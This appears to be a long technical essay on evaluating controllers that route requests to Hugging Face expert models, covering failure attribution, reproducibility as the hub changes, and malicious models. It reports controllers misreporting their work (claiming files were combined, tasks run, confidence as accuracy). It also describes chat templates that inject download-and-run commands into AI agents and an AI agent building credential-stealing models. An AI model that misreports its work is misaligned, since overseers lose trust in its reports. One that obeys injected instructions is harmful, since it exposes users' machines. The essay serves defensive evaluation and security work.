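The paper's definitions explain much of the conflict. Shen and colleagues define the "passing rate" as whether a plan or model "can be successfully executed", which is close to workability in ModelSelect-Bench. A plan can run successfully even if it captions an invoice instead of reading it. The 23-point gap therefore includes bad plans and unsuitable models, so it is a poor estimate of how often the expert models or the reply went wrong. "Rationality", which is whether the plan or model suits the request, is the better starting point for that estimate.

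The 3-point gap isn't reliable. The success rate alone has a margin of error of about 8 points. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that bad plans and bad model choices are independent. If they tended to affect the same requests, as many as 78% of requests could have had both a sensible plan and sensible models. If they never affected the same request, the figure would be 63%. The later stages could therefore have lost anywhere from almost no requests to about 15% of all requests.

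The percentages may also count different things. Three experts rating 130 requests would give 390 verdicts, and the success rates correspond exactly to 246, 61 and 27 successes out of 390. None of the percentages for plans and models corresponds to a whole number out of 390, perhaps because the experts rated each model separately or skipped some requests. If 93.89% is the share of individual models that can run, and a request needs four of them, the chance that all four can run is about 78% (0.9389⁴). Multiplying that by the plan's passing rate gives 71%, which reduces the 23-point gap to 8 points.

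GPT-3.5 satisfied about 80% as many requests as it planned sensibly (63.08 / 78.47), compared with 27% for Vicuna and 22% for Alpaca. All three controllers were meant to use the same hub, so the quality of the expert models can't easily explain this difference. Vicuna and Alpaca must often have failed when choosing models or writing replies, even when their plans were reasonable.

### Replacing one stage at a time

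A more reliable way to trace failures is to run the same requests again with one stage corrected. The evaluator first supplies a correct plan and lets the controller do the rest. Next, the evaluator also supplies good models, and then also the correct results from those models, so that the controller only has to write the reply. Here is what this might look like for 200 requests, with invented figures:

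| What the evaluator supplies | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | |
| Correct plans | 75% | 12 points |
| Correct plans and good models | 82% | 7 points |
| Correct plans, good models and correct results | 96% | 14 points |

In this example, improving the controller's planning could add at most 12 points. Choosing better models would then add 7. The 14 points in the last row come from expert models that made mistakes or didn't run at all, which better planning wouldn't fix. The remaining 4% are failures in the reply.

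The 7-point gain is a net improvement of 14 requests. If 16 requests improved and 2 got worse, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so the gain is probably real. A few requests can get worse by chance because language models and image generators give different results each time. Running each request several times would reduce this effect.

A request can also have both a bad plan and a bad reply. Correcting the plan then wouldn't fix the result, and the table would count only the failed reply. Scoring the original plans separately shows how many requests had both faults.

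Preparing correct material for every stage takes the most work. For the invoice, somebody has to write the plan, find a model that reads print well and record the number. A generated picture has no single correct result, so the evaluator can use one that people have already accepted. Once this material exists, testing a new controller's replies takes only one call per request, because the program can supply the stored results instead of running any expert models.

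This method needs a system where the evaluator can record and replace every step. TAE-Bench, the benchmark in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), makes this possible by disabling the agent program's built-in tools, so the agent has to open every file and make every calculation through one server with 27 tools. Its developers also made sure that those tools are enough to complete all 191 tasks. Otherwise, a missing tool could look like a mistake by the controller.

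Many researchers instead read the logs and label each failure. Liu and colleagues did this by hand for TOBench and found that wrong tools and wrong inputs were the most widespread problems, while stronger models more often misread images or stopped without checking their work. In AGENTVISTA, where Gemini 3 Flash assigned the labels, the most common fault was misidentifying something in a picture. Labels like these help find problems, but they don't show whether fixing the labelled mistake would have led to a good result.

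### Faults in HuggingGPT's demonstrations

HuggingGPT's published demonstrations include several faults that a success rate could hide. In the outline-drawing conversation, the plan used the original photograph by mistake. The drawing model still produced a picture of animals in a zoo, so someone who looked only at the final picture might accept it. To catch the fault, an evaluator has to compare the plan's input with the file the user meant.

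In that conversation, the user wanted a new picture based on the outline, but ChatGPT's reply described the request as one for an outline image. It then praised the result for highlighting the edges of the objects. ChatGPT never saw the picture, so it must have guessed at its contents.

In another reply, ChatGPT treated a model's confidence as its accuracy. A user asked for the names in a sentence, and the expert model found "People's Daily" with a score of 0.9992. ChatGPT told the user that the results were "very accurate" and cited the score as evidence. But the score only measures how strongly the model preferred that label. To measure accuracy, evaluators have to compare the model's labels with correct ones on many sentences. They can also check whether the scores are calibrated, for example whether about 90% of the labels with a score near 0.9 are right.

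Some scores aren't probabilities of competing answers. In the tiger example, the scores for "sitting" and "laying down" add up to 1.57, although the tiger can't have been doing both. Even if ChatGPT had copied one of these scores correctly, it would have been wrong to present it as the chance that the tiger was lying down.

ChatGPT also described work that hadn't happened. For the dubbed astronaut video, the plan had one task to generate the video and another to generate the speech. The log lists two separate files, but ChatGPT said it had combined them. In the dog example, ChatGPT listed document question answering among the tasks it had run, though the plan had no such task. The speech model for the astronaut video may also have been a bad choice, because its name, facebook/tts_transformer-es-css10, includes the code for Spanish and the title was in English.

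A program could catch many of these false statements by comparing the numbers, files and steps in the reply with the log. For example, in the zoo conversation ChatGPT wrote that every detected animal had a score of at least 0.997, but the log lists one giraffe at 0.969. This check takes little enough computation to run on every request, but it can't catch a wrong result that ChatGPT copied correctly from an expert model.

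### Wrong results that the controller doesn't notice

Controllers sometimes answer confidently even after their tools have failed. In one M³-Bench example, a user showed Qwen2.5-VL-72B a film title and asked where the film was playing near New York. The model called tools that didn't exist, received only error messages, and told the user that the film wasn't showing there.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a less obvious mistake in the same benchmark. A user showed it pictures of two landmarks and asked which place had cleaner air. The model mistook a building in Tokyo for one in Xining, China, and then failed to get air-quality data for either place. It instead used typical ranges of 50–150 for Beijing and 30–80 for Xining, where lower is better. It then recommended Beijing, although its own figures showed cleaner air in Xining.

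Checking that tools ran without errors won't catch every failure. When Zhou and colleagues sorted tool calls by outcome, they counted a correctly written call as successful even if the service couldn't find what was requested. A tool can also return a wrong result. In one TOBench failure, an agent didn't align a speech transcript with the original video and used the wrong frames as evidence. In another, an agent delivered a presentation with overlapping elements because it never looked at the finished slides.

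These examples show what can go wrong but not how often controllers miss a bad result. An evaluator can measure that by taking requests for which the expert models gave correct results, changing one result, and having the controller write a new reply. For the invoice, the evaluator might change one digit. HuggingGPT's ChatGPT could not have detected the change because it had no access to the invoice image. A controller that accepts images could detect it, but only if it checked the image again instead of relying on the text.

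The test also needs unchanged results, to count how often the controller rejects a correct one. Suppose that 10% of expert results are wrong, and that the controller catches 80% of those but objects to 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 results, it would raise 80 justified objections and 90 mistaken ones. Acting on all of them could waste time or replace good results with worse ones.

Running a second expert model and comparing the results can help catch errors, as it could have when one model mistook a tiger for a zebra. But many hub models are derived from the same few base models and may share their mistakes. Planting an error in one model's output wouldn't reveal these shared mistakes, so the evaluator also needs a sample of real errors, such as cases where several models misread an invoice in the same way.

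### Comparing the controller with one multimodal model

A controller's success rate doesn't show whether the expert models were worth using. To find that out, the evaluator has to give the same requests to one multimodal model, which can take in images or sound directly, and judge its results in the same way. Requests for a video or recording that the single model can't produce belong in a separate group, because they could otherwise make the controller look better than it is at tasks both can attempt, such as reading invoices.

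It helps to record the outcome for each request as well as the two totals. Suppose that, out of 200 requests, both systems succeed on 110, only the controller on 30, only the single model on 20, and neither on 40. The controller succeeds on 70% of requests and the single model on 65%. The margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so the controller may not really be better. The 20 requests that only the single model got right are the ones to examine, because a less accurate expert may have replaced the model's own correct reading.

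MKA gives some reason to expect this. Singh and colleagues observed that agents often convert pictures and documents to text with unreliable tools, even though the underlying models can read the images much better directly. When they removed Gemini 4 Carbon's tool for viewing images, its score on the harder criteria fell by about 5.9 points and it wrote 1.4 times as many tokens. Its workarounds recovered part of the score on clean drawings but failed on photographs and medical images. A hub controller that sends every picture to a captioning model could lose information in the same way.

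AGENTVISTA comes closest to the comparison that a hub controller needs, though its tools search the web and run code instead of calling hub models. It has 209 difficult questions about real photographs and diagrams:

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | 13.40% |
| Image processing only | 20.10% | 17.22% |
| Search only | 26.32% | 13.40% |
| All | 27.27% | 17.70% |

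The tools helped both models. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from search, which let it look up facts that weren't in the picture, while the tools for cropping and measuring images added only about 2 points by themselves. But those image tools accounted for almost all of Claude's gain, and search alone added nothing. A set of expert models that helps one controller may therefore do little for another.

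Both gains are probably larger than they would be for ordinary requests. Before the test, Su and colleagues removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without tools, and kept only those that needed at least two types of tool. That makes sense for a benchmark of tool use, but it excludes many requests that a single model would handle well. An evaluator who wants to know whether to use a controller at all should draw requests from real use, without filtering out the easy ones. The synthetic test in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* usefully includes a group of requests that need no tool.

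Chance may also explain Claude's 4.3-point gain, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points for 209 questions. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3 Flash scored 21.05% on its first run, but attempts picked at random from larger sets scored between 17.09% and 19.11%. The same model's score can thus vary by up to 4 points without any change to its tools.

That experiment also shows why a test should give both systems the same amount of computing. When Gemini 3 Flash answered each question 16 times and picked the answer it rated best, its score rose by almost 10 points to 30.62%, about as much as Gemini 3 Pro gained from its tools. A controller with several expert models may use as much computing as several attempts by a single model, so a fair test would let the single model make those attempts too.

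## Keeping results comparable while the catalogue changes

Suppose a team tests a controller on 200 requests in January and gets a success rate of 63%. In July it runs the same test and gets 57%. The controller may have got worse, but the hub has also changed since January, and the services that run its models may have changed too. The team can tell which change mattered only if it kept some of these things fixed and recorded the rest.

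### What can change between two runs

| What changes | How the change shows in the scores |
|---|---|
| The controller | Plans, choices of model and replies can all differ |
| The hub's ranking | Plans stay the same, but the controller chooses from different candidates |
| A model card | The controller picks a different model from the same candidates |
| The weights (trained parameters) behind a model's name | Plans and choices stay the same, but the outputs differ |
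| The endpoint | Tasks fail, or the controller uses a substitute model |
| Time limits | Slow models and long plans fail more often |
| Hardware and software | Outputs differ slightly, or a model no longer loads |

Comparing the logs of the two runs narrows down the cause. If a request has the same plan, models and inputs both times but a different transcript, the controller isn't responsible. The remaining causes are harder to separate. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested open language models through a commercial service and could select them only by name. If the company had replaced a model without renaming it, the change in results would have looked like random variation.

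Time limits can produce false findings about models. Sarkar's program allowed each model 60 seconds and logged anything slower as a connection failure. An early version of the study therefore described the models of two developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, as inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that finding because the time limit was the most likely cause, but the models were no longer available by then, so nobody could check. In a later test of 11 models, one took 77.7 seconds to give a valid answer. Eight failed when their output was limited to 1,500 tokens but succeeded with a limit of 8,000. HuggingGPT's time limit of about 40 seconds could similarly make a slow video generator appear to be missing.

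### How often models change or disappear

The controller is often the first part to become unavailable. Shen and colleagues used three OpenAI models, and OpenAI has since withdrawn one of them, text-davinci-003, so nobody can repeat that part of their work exactly. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, providers had retired or marked for retirement at least one model used in 71.6% of these papers, and had shut down at least one used in 34.3%. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that 41.6% of model mentions in biomedical papers referred to models with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication.

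Expert models rarely disappear from the hub, but even popular ones can. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models, 95 of which (0.18%) became inaccessible during the study. HuggingGPT's task list gives runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 as its example of a text-to-image model. According to the hub user muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, that model has been unavailable since August 2024. Copies exist under other names, but a program that requests the original gets an error, and the name could return with different contents if another publisher took it over.

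Changes to the weights are harder to notice than deletions. Ajibode and colleagues found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. Most models probably change little, though, since *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% had fewer than five commits (saved changes to their files). The median gap between commits was 27 minutes and the mean was 52.6 days, so publishers seem to make many of their changes in quick succession. An evaluator should worry most about the minority of models whose publishers keep working on them.

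The ranking by downloads changes much faster. Jones and colleagues compared the 1,000 most downloaded models on four dates between June 2022 and April 2024, and about half the list changed each time. Across the four dates, 2,535 different models appeared on it, compared with 1,127 packages on the equivalent list for NPM, a registry of JavaScript software. These figures cover the whole hub, so the top five models for one task type may change more or less than this. The number of models on the hub has also grown about sevenfold. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) counted 371,000 in October 2023, and there were 2.67 million in February 2026.

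A model can stay on the hub and still be impossible to call. In 2025, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that only 5.96% of 1.86 million models could be used without downloading and running them. Sarkar measured how quickly hosted models can disappear. The study named 15 models and made its measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of them, including four of the eight in the main comparison. This shows that a test can become unrepeatable in ten weeks, although the same rate can't be applied to every endpoint because this was one company clearing out its older models.

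A model that downloads successfully may still fail to run. *Bolo* (Li, Petrovic and Park, 2026) used Hugging Face's standard code to test models with above-average downloads. On average across task types, 69.3% ran, rising to 88% after missing software was installed. The models were tested only once, so these figures don't show how quickly models stop working. But they suggest that a software update could change which candidates a controller can use, even if the models on the hub stayed the same.

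### Hosted inference since 2023

When Shen and colleagues built HuggingGPT, Hugging Face ran its cloud endpoints itself. Heise online's *Hugging Face offers serverless inferences by third parties, at no extra cost* reports that it later opened the service to outside companies, beginning with SambaNova, Replicate, Together AI and Fal. By August 2026, it listed 18 providers, and SambaNova was no longer among them. According to Hugging Face's *HF Inference*, the company's own service has focused since July 2025 on models that run on ordinary processors, such as text classifiers. A controller will therefore usually have to call an outside provider to get a picture or video.

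Automatic routing makes these services more reliable but the tests less repeatable. If the provider Hugging Face would normally pick is unavailable, the call goes to another, so two calls to the same model within one test can run on different companies' hardware. An evaluator can prevent this by adding the provider's name to the model's, as in "openai/gpt-oss-120b:groq". However, an outage at that provider then counts as a failure, even though an ordinary user's call would have gone to another provider.

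In June 2025, users of Hugging Face's forum discussed a fault that made the hosted service return a "not found" error for all models. Any plan that used the service would have scored close to zero in a test run during that fault. In another thread, a user reported that a hosted model gave different results from a local copy of the same version.

HuggingGPT's demonstration had stopped working by December 2025. Its page gives no cause, so it is unclear whether missing models were responsible. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the hosted service may change again.

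### Longer plans stop working sooner

Even a small rate of disappearance matters when a plan needs several models. Suppose that each model has a 2% chance of disappearing every month, independently of the others. This rate is invented. The chance that a plan with n models still runs after m months is

0.98^(n × m)

| Months after the test | Plans with one model | Plans with four models |
|---|---|---|
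| 1 | 98% | 92% |
| 6 | 89% | 62% |
| 12 | 78% | 38% |
| 24 | 62% | 14% |

If the controller at first satisfied 63% of requests that need four models, and nobody replaced the models that went missing, its success rate on those requests would fall to about 24% after a year (0.63 × 0.38). It would also seem to have become especially bad at long requests, although its planning hadn't changed.

The share of plans that still run depends heavily on how fast models disappear. If 0.18% of models disappeared every month, 92% of four-model plans would still run after a year. If half of the models disappeared in ten weeks, as in Sarkar's main comparison, only about 6% would still run at the end. Models also tend to disappear together. The ten that Sarkar lost disappeared on two days. In the invented example, if all four models in a plan always disappeared at the same time, 78% of the plans would still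 run after a year instead of 38%.

HuggingGPT can replace a missing model because its controller chooses only from models with a running endpoint. Substitution limits the fall in the success rate, but a later test then measures different expert models than an earlier one. Evaluators should therefore report how many plans used a substitute, along with the success rate.

### Ways to keep the catalogue fixed

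The easiest remedy is to pin each model to a fixed version. Every commit on Hugging Face has its own identifier, which a program can use to download that exact version instead of the latest one. But a call to a hosted endpoint usually specifies only the model's name, so the evaluator has to trust the provider to run the right version. Pinning also doesn't help if the publisher has deleted the model.

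To test how a controller chooses models, the evaluator can save the candidate list for each task, with the descriptions, download counts and other details that the controller received. A new controller can then choose from the same list years later, even if some of the models no longer run. Testing the finished results still requires the models themselves.

#### Local copies

With local copies, evaluators can keep using models that have been deleted from the hub. After the picture generator was removed, Dhruv Nair explained in a post on the hub that people who had saved it on their own machines could still load it, while code that looked for the original on the hub failed. However, storing the 1,110 models in ModelSelect-Bench's pool would take over 2 terabytes if they averaged 2 gigabytes each, and somebody would have to supply machines able to run them.

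The copy should include the surrounding software, since nearly a fifth of the models in the Bolo study needed extra packages. An AI agent can sometimes repair a model that no longer runs, but the evaluator has to check the repair. Li and colleagues had agents write or correct the code for models that still failed. Of 481 programs that then ran without errors, a human expert confirmed that at least 67 (14%) didn't run the model properly. Such a program might ignore its input and print a few meaningless lines, or load a different model, and it would still pass a test that only looked for error messages.

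Another team may be unable to obtain the same models, because some publishers make users request access or accept a licence first. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 662 discussions about popular models on the hub and found that access and licensing came up more often than any other specific topic. Access can also change later. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) lists changes in access policy among the reasons software projects switch to other models. An evaluator who wants others to repeat the test should prefer models whose licences allow anyone to share copies.

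#### Recorded and simulated responses

A test can also replay the expert models' earlier outputs instead of running the models again. This works well when the inputs are fixed, as when the same text reader is given the same invoice image, but less well when the controller writes the input. "A girl reading a book" and "a girl who is reading" could both be good instructions for a picture generator, but a saved picture made from the first doesn't show what the generator would have drawn from the second.

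*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) adds simulation to ToolBench, an earlier benchmark that called thousands of live web services, many of which stopped working or changed. StableToolBench stores earlier responses. When it can no longer reach a service, a language model writes a plausible response, guided by the service's documentation and examples of real calls.

Simulated responses are useful for testing whether a hub controller passes the right inputs and handles errors, but they are a poor substitute for an expert model's actual work. A language model asked to imitate a captioning model may describe the picture better than the real one would, which would hide mistakes the controller should catch. The simulator can change or disappear too, so the evaluator has to pin its version.

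### Repeating runs and reporting the spread

Runs can differ even when the catalogue is fixed. Shen and colleagues set ChatGPT's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0. That makes the output steadier, but earlier research that Sarkar cites found that it doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Sarkar had language models repeatedly list the rules and conditions in the same prompts, and for 72% of the model-prompt combinations, the lists didn't all match.

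Suppose the team in the opening example had run its January test five times, with success rates of 61%, 64%, 62%, 66% and 62%. The average is 63% and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, is 2 points. For one later run, the difference from that average would have to be larger than

2.78 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 6.1 points

to be hard to explain by chance. (The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.) A single result of 57% in July is therefore just within the range that could occur without any change. If the team ran the July test five times too, with a similar spread, a difference of about 3 points between the averages would be enough:

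2.31 × 2 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 2.9 points

Running each request five times would take 4,000 expert runs on each date, with 200 requests and four expert models per plan. Repeating the same requests doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the controller would do on others, where the margin of error with 200 requests is still about 7 points.

Rankings need the same caution as averages. Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they answered, then resampled the prompts thousands of times and ranked the models again each time. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the first-placed model stayed first in only 68%, and the middle four each kept their places less than half the time. The original ranking therefore identified the least consistent model more reliably than the most consistent one.

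The way an evaluator combines repeated runs can also change the results. Sarkar tested some prompts more than once and had to decide which results to keep. Two reasonable rules gave different figures for four of the eight models and shifted the overall share of perfectly consistent results by 7.1 points. Comparing such rules requires the separate results from each round of testing, not just the final averages. Sarkar also recommends stating which rule produced the published figures.

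### A frozen catalogue or the live hub

A frozen catalogue, with saved candidate lists and pinned local models, lets an evaluator compare controllers from different years. But it gradually becomes less like the hub people use. It can't reward a controller for finding new models well, and its endpoints fail only if the evaluator makes them fail. Later controllers may also have been trained on the old models' names and reviews, which could give them an unfair advantage.

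A test on the live hub is affected by new models, missing endpoints and changes to the search. Hugging Face occasionally adds experimental tools to its MCP server, so an unchanged assistant may have new ways to search. Live testing is closer to what users experience, but nobody can recreate the conditions later.

The best solution is to report results with both a saved catalogue and the live hub. Suppose the team saved the catalogue in January, when the average success rate was 63%. In July, the current version of the controller averages 66% with the saved catalogue and 57% on the live hub, with five runs of each. The controller seems to have improved by 3 points, while the change of catalogue lowered its success rate by 9. If the team had run only the live test, it might have tried to fix the controller when it should have been looking for missing or altered models, and with only the saved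 catalogue it would have reported an improvement while users were getting worse results.

A frozen catalogue needs replacing eventually, perhaps once a year. At the changeover, the evaluator can run the same controllers on the old and new versions to estimate how much of any difference in scores comes from the new catalogue. Every score from the live hub needs a date. Two controllers being compared there should run during the same hours, with alternating requests, so that an outage affects both.

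### What a report of the test should record

Another team needs the following to repeat a test or to work out why its own results differ:

- The requests, input files and rules for judging success, including the exact version and prompt of any model judge.
- The controller's exact version, its settings and every prompt it received, with the demonstrations.
- The date and time of each run.
- The way the program found candidates, and the saved candidate lists with the descriptions and statistics the controller saw.
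- The full name and version identifier of every expert model, and whether it needs special access.
- The provider of each endpoint, and whether calls could switch to another. Hugging Face's *Hub API* explains how to list the models that each provider serves, and the evaluator can save that list on the day of the test.
- All limits on time, output length and retries, and how the program counts a call that exceeds them.
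- The hardware, the versions of the software and the tools available to the controller.
- The complete log of each run, with plans, choices, inputs, outputs, errors and substitutions.
- The number of runs, the result of each one, and the rules for combining or leaving out results.
- Which scores come from the frozen catalogue and which from the live hub.

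## Checking a model before running it

Pinning and local copies keep a test repeatable, but they don't make a model safe. A few models on the hub contain programs that steal passwords or take over a computer, and sometimes just loading the model starts them. Someone who downloads a model by hand can look at it first. When a controller chooses and runs models by itself, nobody does that, so its developer has to build in the checks.

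### How loading a model can run a program

A model consists mostly of numbers, which are harmless to read, but some file formats also store instructions, which can be dangerous. One such format is pickle, which comes from Python and is the default for PyTorch, the software behind many hub models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is basically a stack of instructions for rebuilding data. Those instructions can also call other functions on the computer, so loading a pickle file could delete documents or contact a server before the model runs.

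Some models also come with their own Python code, usually because they have an uncommon design. Hugging Face's loading software runs this code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. A developer who wants a controller to work with as many models as possible may be tempted to leave the setting on for all of them.

Most language models also have a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Common software stops a template from running programs directly. But a template can still add instructions that the user never sees, and an agent with permission to run commands might follow them.

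HuggingGPT's controller would have had little chance of noticing any of this, because it received no list of a model's files.

### Abandoned and imitated names

A program usually requests a hub model by the publisher's name and the model's name, as in runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5. If a publisher gives up its name and someone else registers it, the new owner can upload a different model at the same address. A controller with an old list would download the new owner's files without an error. Hive Security lists this "namespace hijacking" among five ways to attack people who use model repositories. Pinning the version protects against it because the new owner's repository wouldn't contain the old version's identifier, so the download would fail.

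Attackers can also use a new name that looks official. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (May 2026) described a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, published as Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Its model card was almost identical to the original's, and it included a file that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Within 18 hours it was the top trending model on the hub.

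That popularity was probably fake. According to Claw Times, the security company HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that liked the model appeared to be auto-generated, and that the download count may have been inflated too. HuggingGPT lists the most downloaded models for its controller, so an attacker could use inflated downloads to get a harmful model onto that list.

### Credential stealers made by an AI agent

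On 24 November 2026, a new account published what looked like a version of the Llama language model. The security company JFrog found that its files contained a program for stealing credentials, such as passwords and access keys, instead of a real model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. JFrog was highly confident that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

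The program ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. It sent the agent's OpenAI key and database password to Hugging Face, which helped JFrog trace the attack. The same account published another model five hours later, with harmful code and no weights at all. Scanners that inspect pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no outside victims. Two of the attack's code files had "evil" in their names, so a person who opened the folder would probably not have run the model. A controller that read only the description would not have seen those names.

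### Five malicious models in a scan of the hub

Two days later, the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models, all in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. They had 2,428 downloads in total. The word "victims" in the title overstates the finding, because one person can download a model several times and downloading these models alone didn't infect anyone.

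An account called Mir2k published two of them. Each file contained a trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer. The trojan was stored after the end of the model's data, where ordinary software never reads. The account uploaded the files with harmless chat templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November. From then on, the model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. Someone who tested the model on 25 November would have seen it behave normally.

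The other three came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake instruction for the agent to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Some controllers have that permission, and "What is" must be among the most common ways to begin a request. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

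Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another source of models for local use, where it had 173 downloads.

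### Why a good scanner raises so many false alarms

Suppose a scanner catches every harmful repository and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Run on all the repositories in the Malspark scan, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms for the five real cases. The share of alarms that are real would be

5 / (5 + 3,273) ≈ 0.15%

or about one in 656. If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, the whole list would take almost seven weeks of full-time work.

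Some scanners have a higher false-alarm rate than that. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that Fickling caught every malicious file in a test and passed 99% of the clean ones. If it wrongly flagged 1% of repositories, a scan of the whole hub would produce about 32,700 false alarms. The testers made the malicious files themselves by adding harmful code to clean ones, so the scanner may miss real attacks that use other methods.

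The hub almost certainly has more than five harmful models. Düzgün's tool looks for harmful chat templates and for data hidden in GGUF files, and Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX repositories before the scan. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported hundreds of malicious models. If there were 500, about 13% of the alarms in the example would be real. But some models that appear malicious are harmless experiments. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that many models in an earlier group flagged by JFrog may have come from security researchers.

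Scanning only a riskier group of models gives a better ratio of correct detections to false alarms. All five Malspark models were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their safety limits. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the hub had more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. A scanner with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag only six or seven of them. But this approach works only until attackers choose different labels.

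Scanning is easier for a controller than for the hub, because the controller needs to scan only the models it might run. With five candidates per task, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag at least one harmless candidate in about 5% of tasks (1 − 0.99⁵). The controller can choose another candidate without anyone investigating the alarm, so it can use a much stricter scanner than would be practical for the whole hub. The exception is a task with only one or two suitable models, such as recognising speech in a smaller language. Evaluators should count how often the scanner leaves the controller with no candidates.

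### What each defence leaves open

The November attacks worked in different ways, so they make a useful test of the defences. The table shows whether each defence would have stopped them:

| Defence | ARTEX credential stealers | Mir2k trojan | timdedid instruction to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors, a safer format for weights | No, the custom code could still run | Yes, but the template could still add a command | No |
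| Refusing custom code | Yes, if the software also blocks unsafe pickle files | No | No |
| Ordinary scanning | Not reliably | No | No |
| Pinning | No | Only a version from before 26 November | No |
| Approved list | If the reviewer noticed the code | If the reviewer found the hidden data, or pinned a version from before 26 November | If the reviewer read the template |
| Isolated model, with no credentials or network | Yes | No, if the user ran the command elsewhere | No, if the agent ran commands elsewhere |
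| Remote endpoint | Yes, for the user's machine | No, if the user had the file and ran the command | No, if the agent ran commands on the user's machine |

#### Safer formats and settings

Safetensors files hold a model's weights but no executable code, and the loading software rejects a file with extra data at the end. Hugging Face advises against using pickle files in production. When only a pickle file is available, the default setting in PyTorch 2.6 and later blocks the kind of harmful code that JFrog found.

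These precautions add little overhead, and a controller should normally have them on, but they depend on the software working properly. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw in June that let malicious models run code. Converting a model to a safer format also carries risks. HiddenLayer once showed how to impersonate Hugging Face's conversion service and replace other people's models.

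#### Scanning

Hugging Face scans files each time a publisher changes a repository, but its scanners have missed harmful models. In one case reported by heise online, two scanners found nothing wrong with a malicious model, and Hugging Face's own pickle scanner apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) later described three critical flaws that could let attackers bypass PickleScan, the most popular scanner for these files.

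A file without a warning hasn't necessarily passed a malware scan. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no label may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. KIberblick adds that the hub's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many models are much larger. A controller should therefore require a completed scan and treat a missing result as a failure.

Scanners can also disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that Hugging Face may label a model "Dangerous" when JFrog's scanner doesn't flag it as malicious, and vice versa. One reason is that some model files contain code for legitimate purposes. The developer has to decide in advance which results will exclude a model. Otherwise the controller may have to interpret conflicting labels with no good basis for doing so.

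#### Approved lists and pinning

Every model on an approved list has passed a person's review. The reviewer can check the publisher's account, read any custom code and the chat template, and scan the files. Mir2k's account was new and had 12 empty repositories named after unreleased models that people expected. A reviewer could have noticed this without opening a model file.

A reviewer's approval should apply to one pinned version of a model. If someone had approved a Mir2k model by name alone on 25 November, the controller would have received the harmful template the next day. As KIberblick points out, pinning shows only that a file hasn't changed, so a pinned file can still be harmful.

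An organisation can also keep its own copies of approved files so that it doesn't have to rely on the hub each time it loads a model. In July 2026, AI agents breached some of Hugging Face's internal databases and service credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

#### Isolation

Isolation is the best protection against a harmful model that nobody has recognised as harmful, because it limits what the model's code can do. The program runs the model in a closed environment that contains only the user's input file and has no credentials or network connection. The ARTEX program would have found no keys there and could not have sent anything out.

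A common compromise is to block every website except the hub, since the program has to download models from it. However, malicious code can still upload stolen data to the hub. The ARTEX program sent stolen credentials to a Hugging Face repository, and *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes another campaign that stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. It is safer to download and check the model in one environment, then run it in another without a network. If the model has to stay connected, the network should allow downloads from the hub but block uploads.

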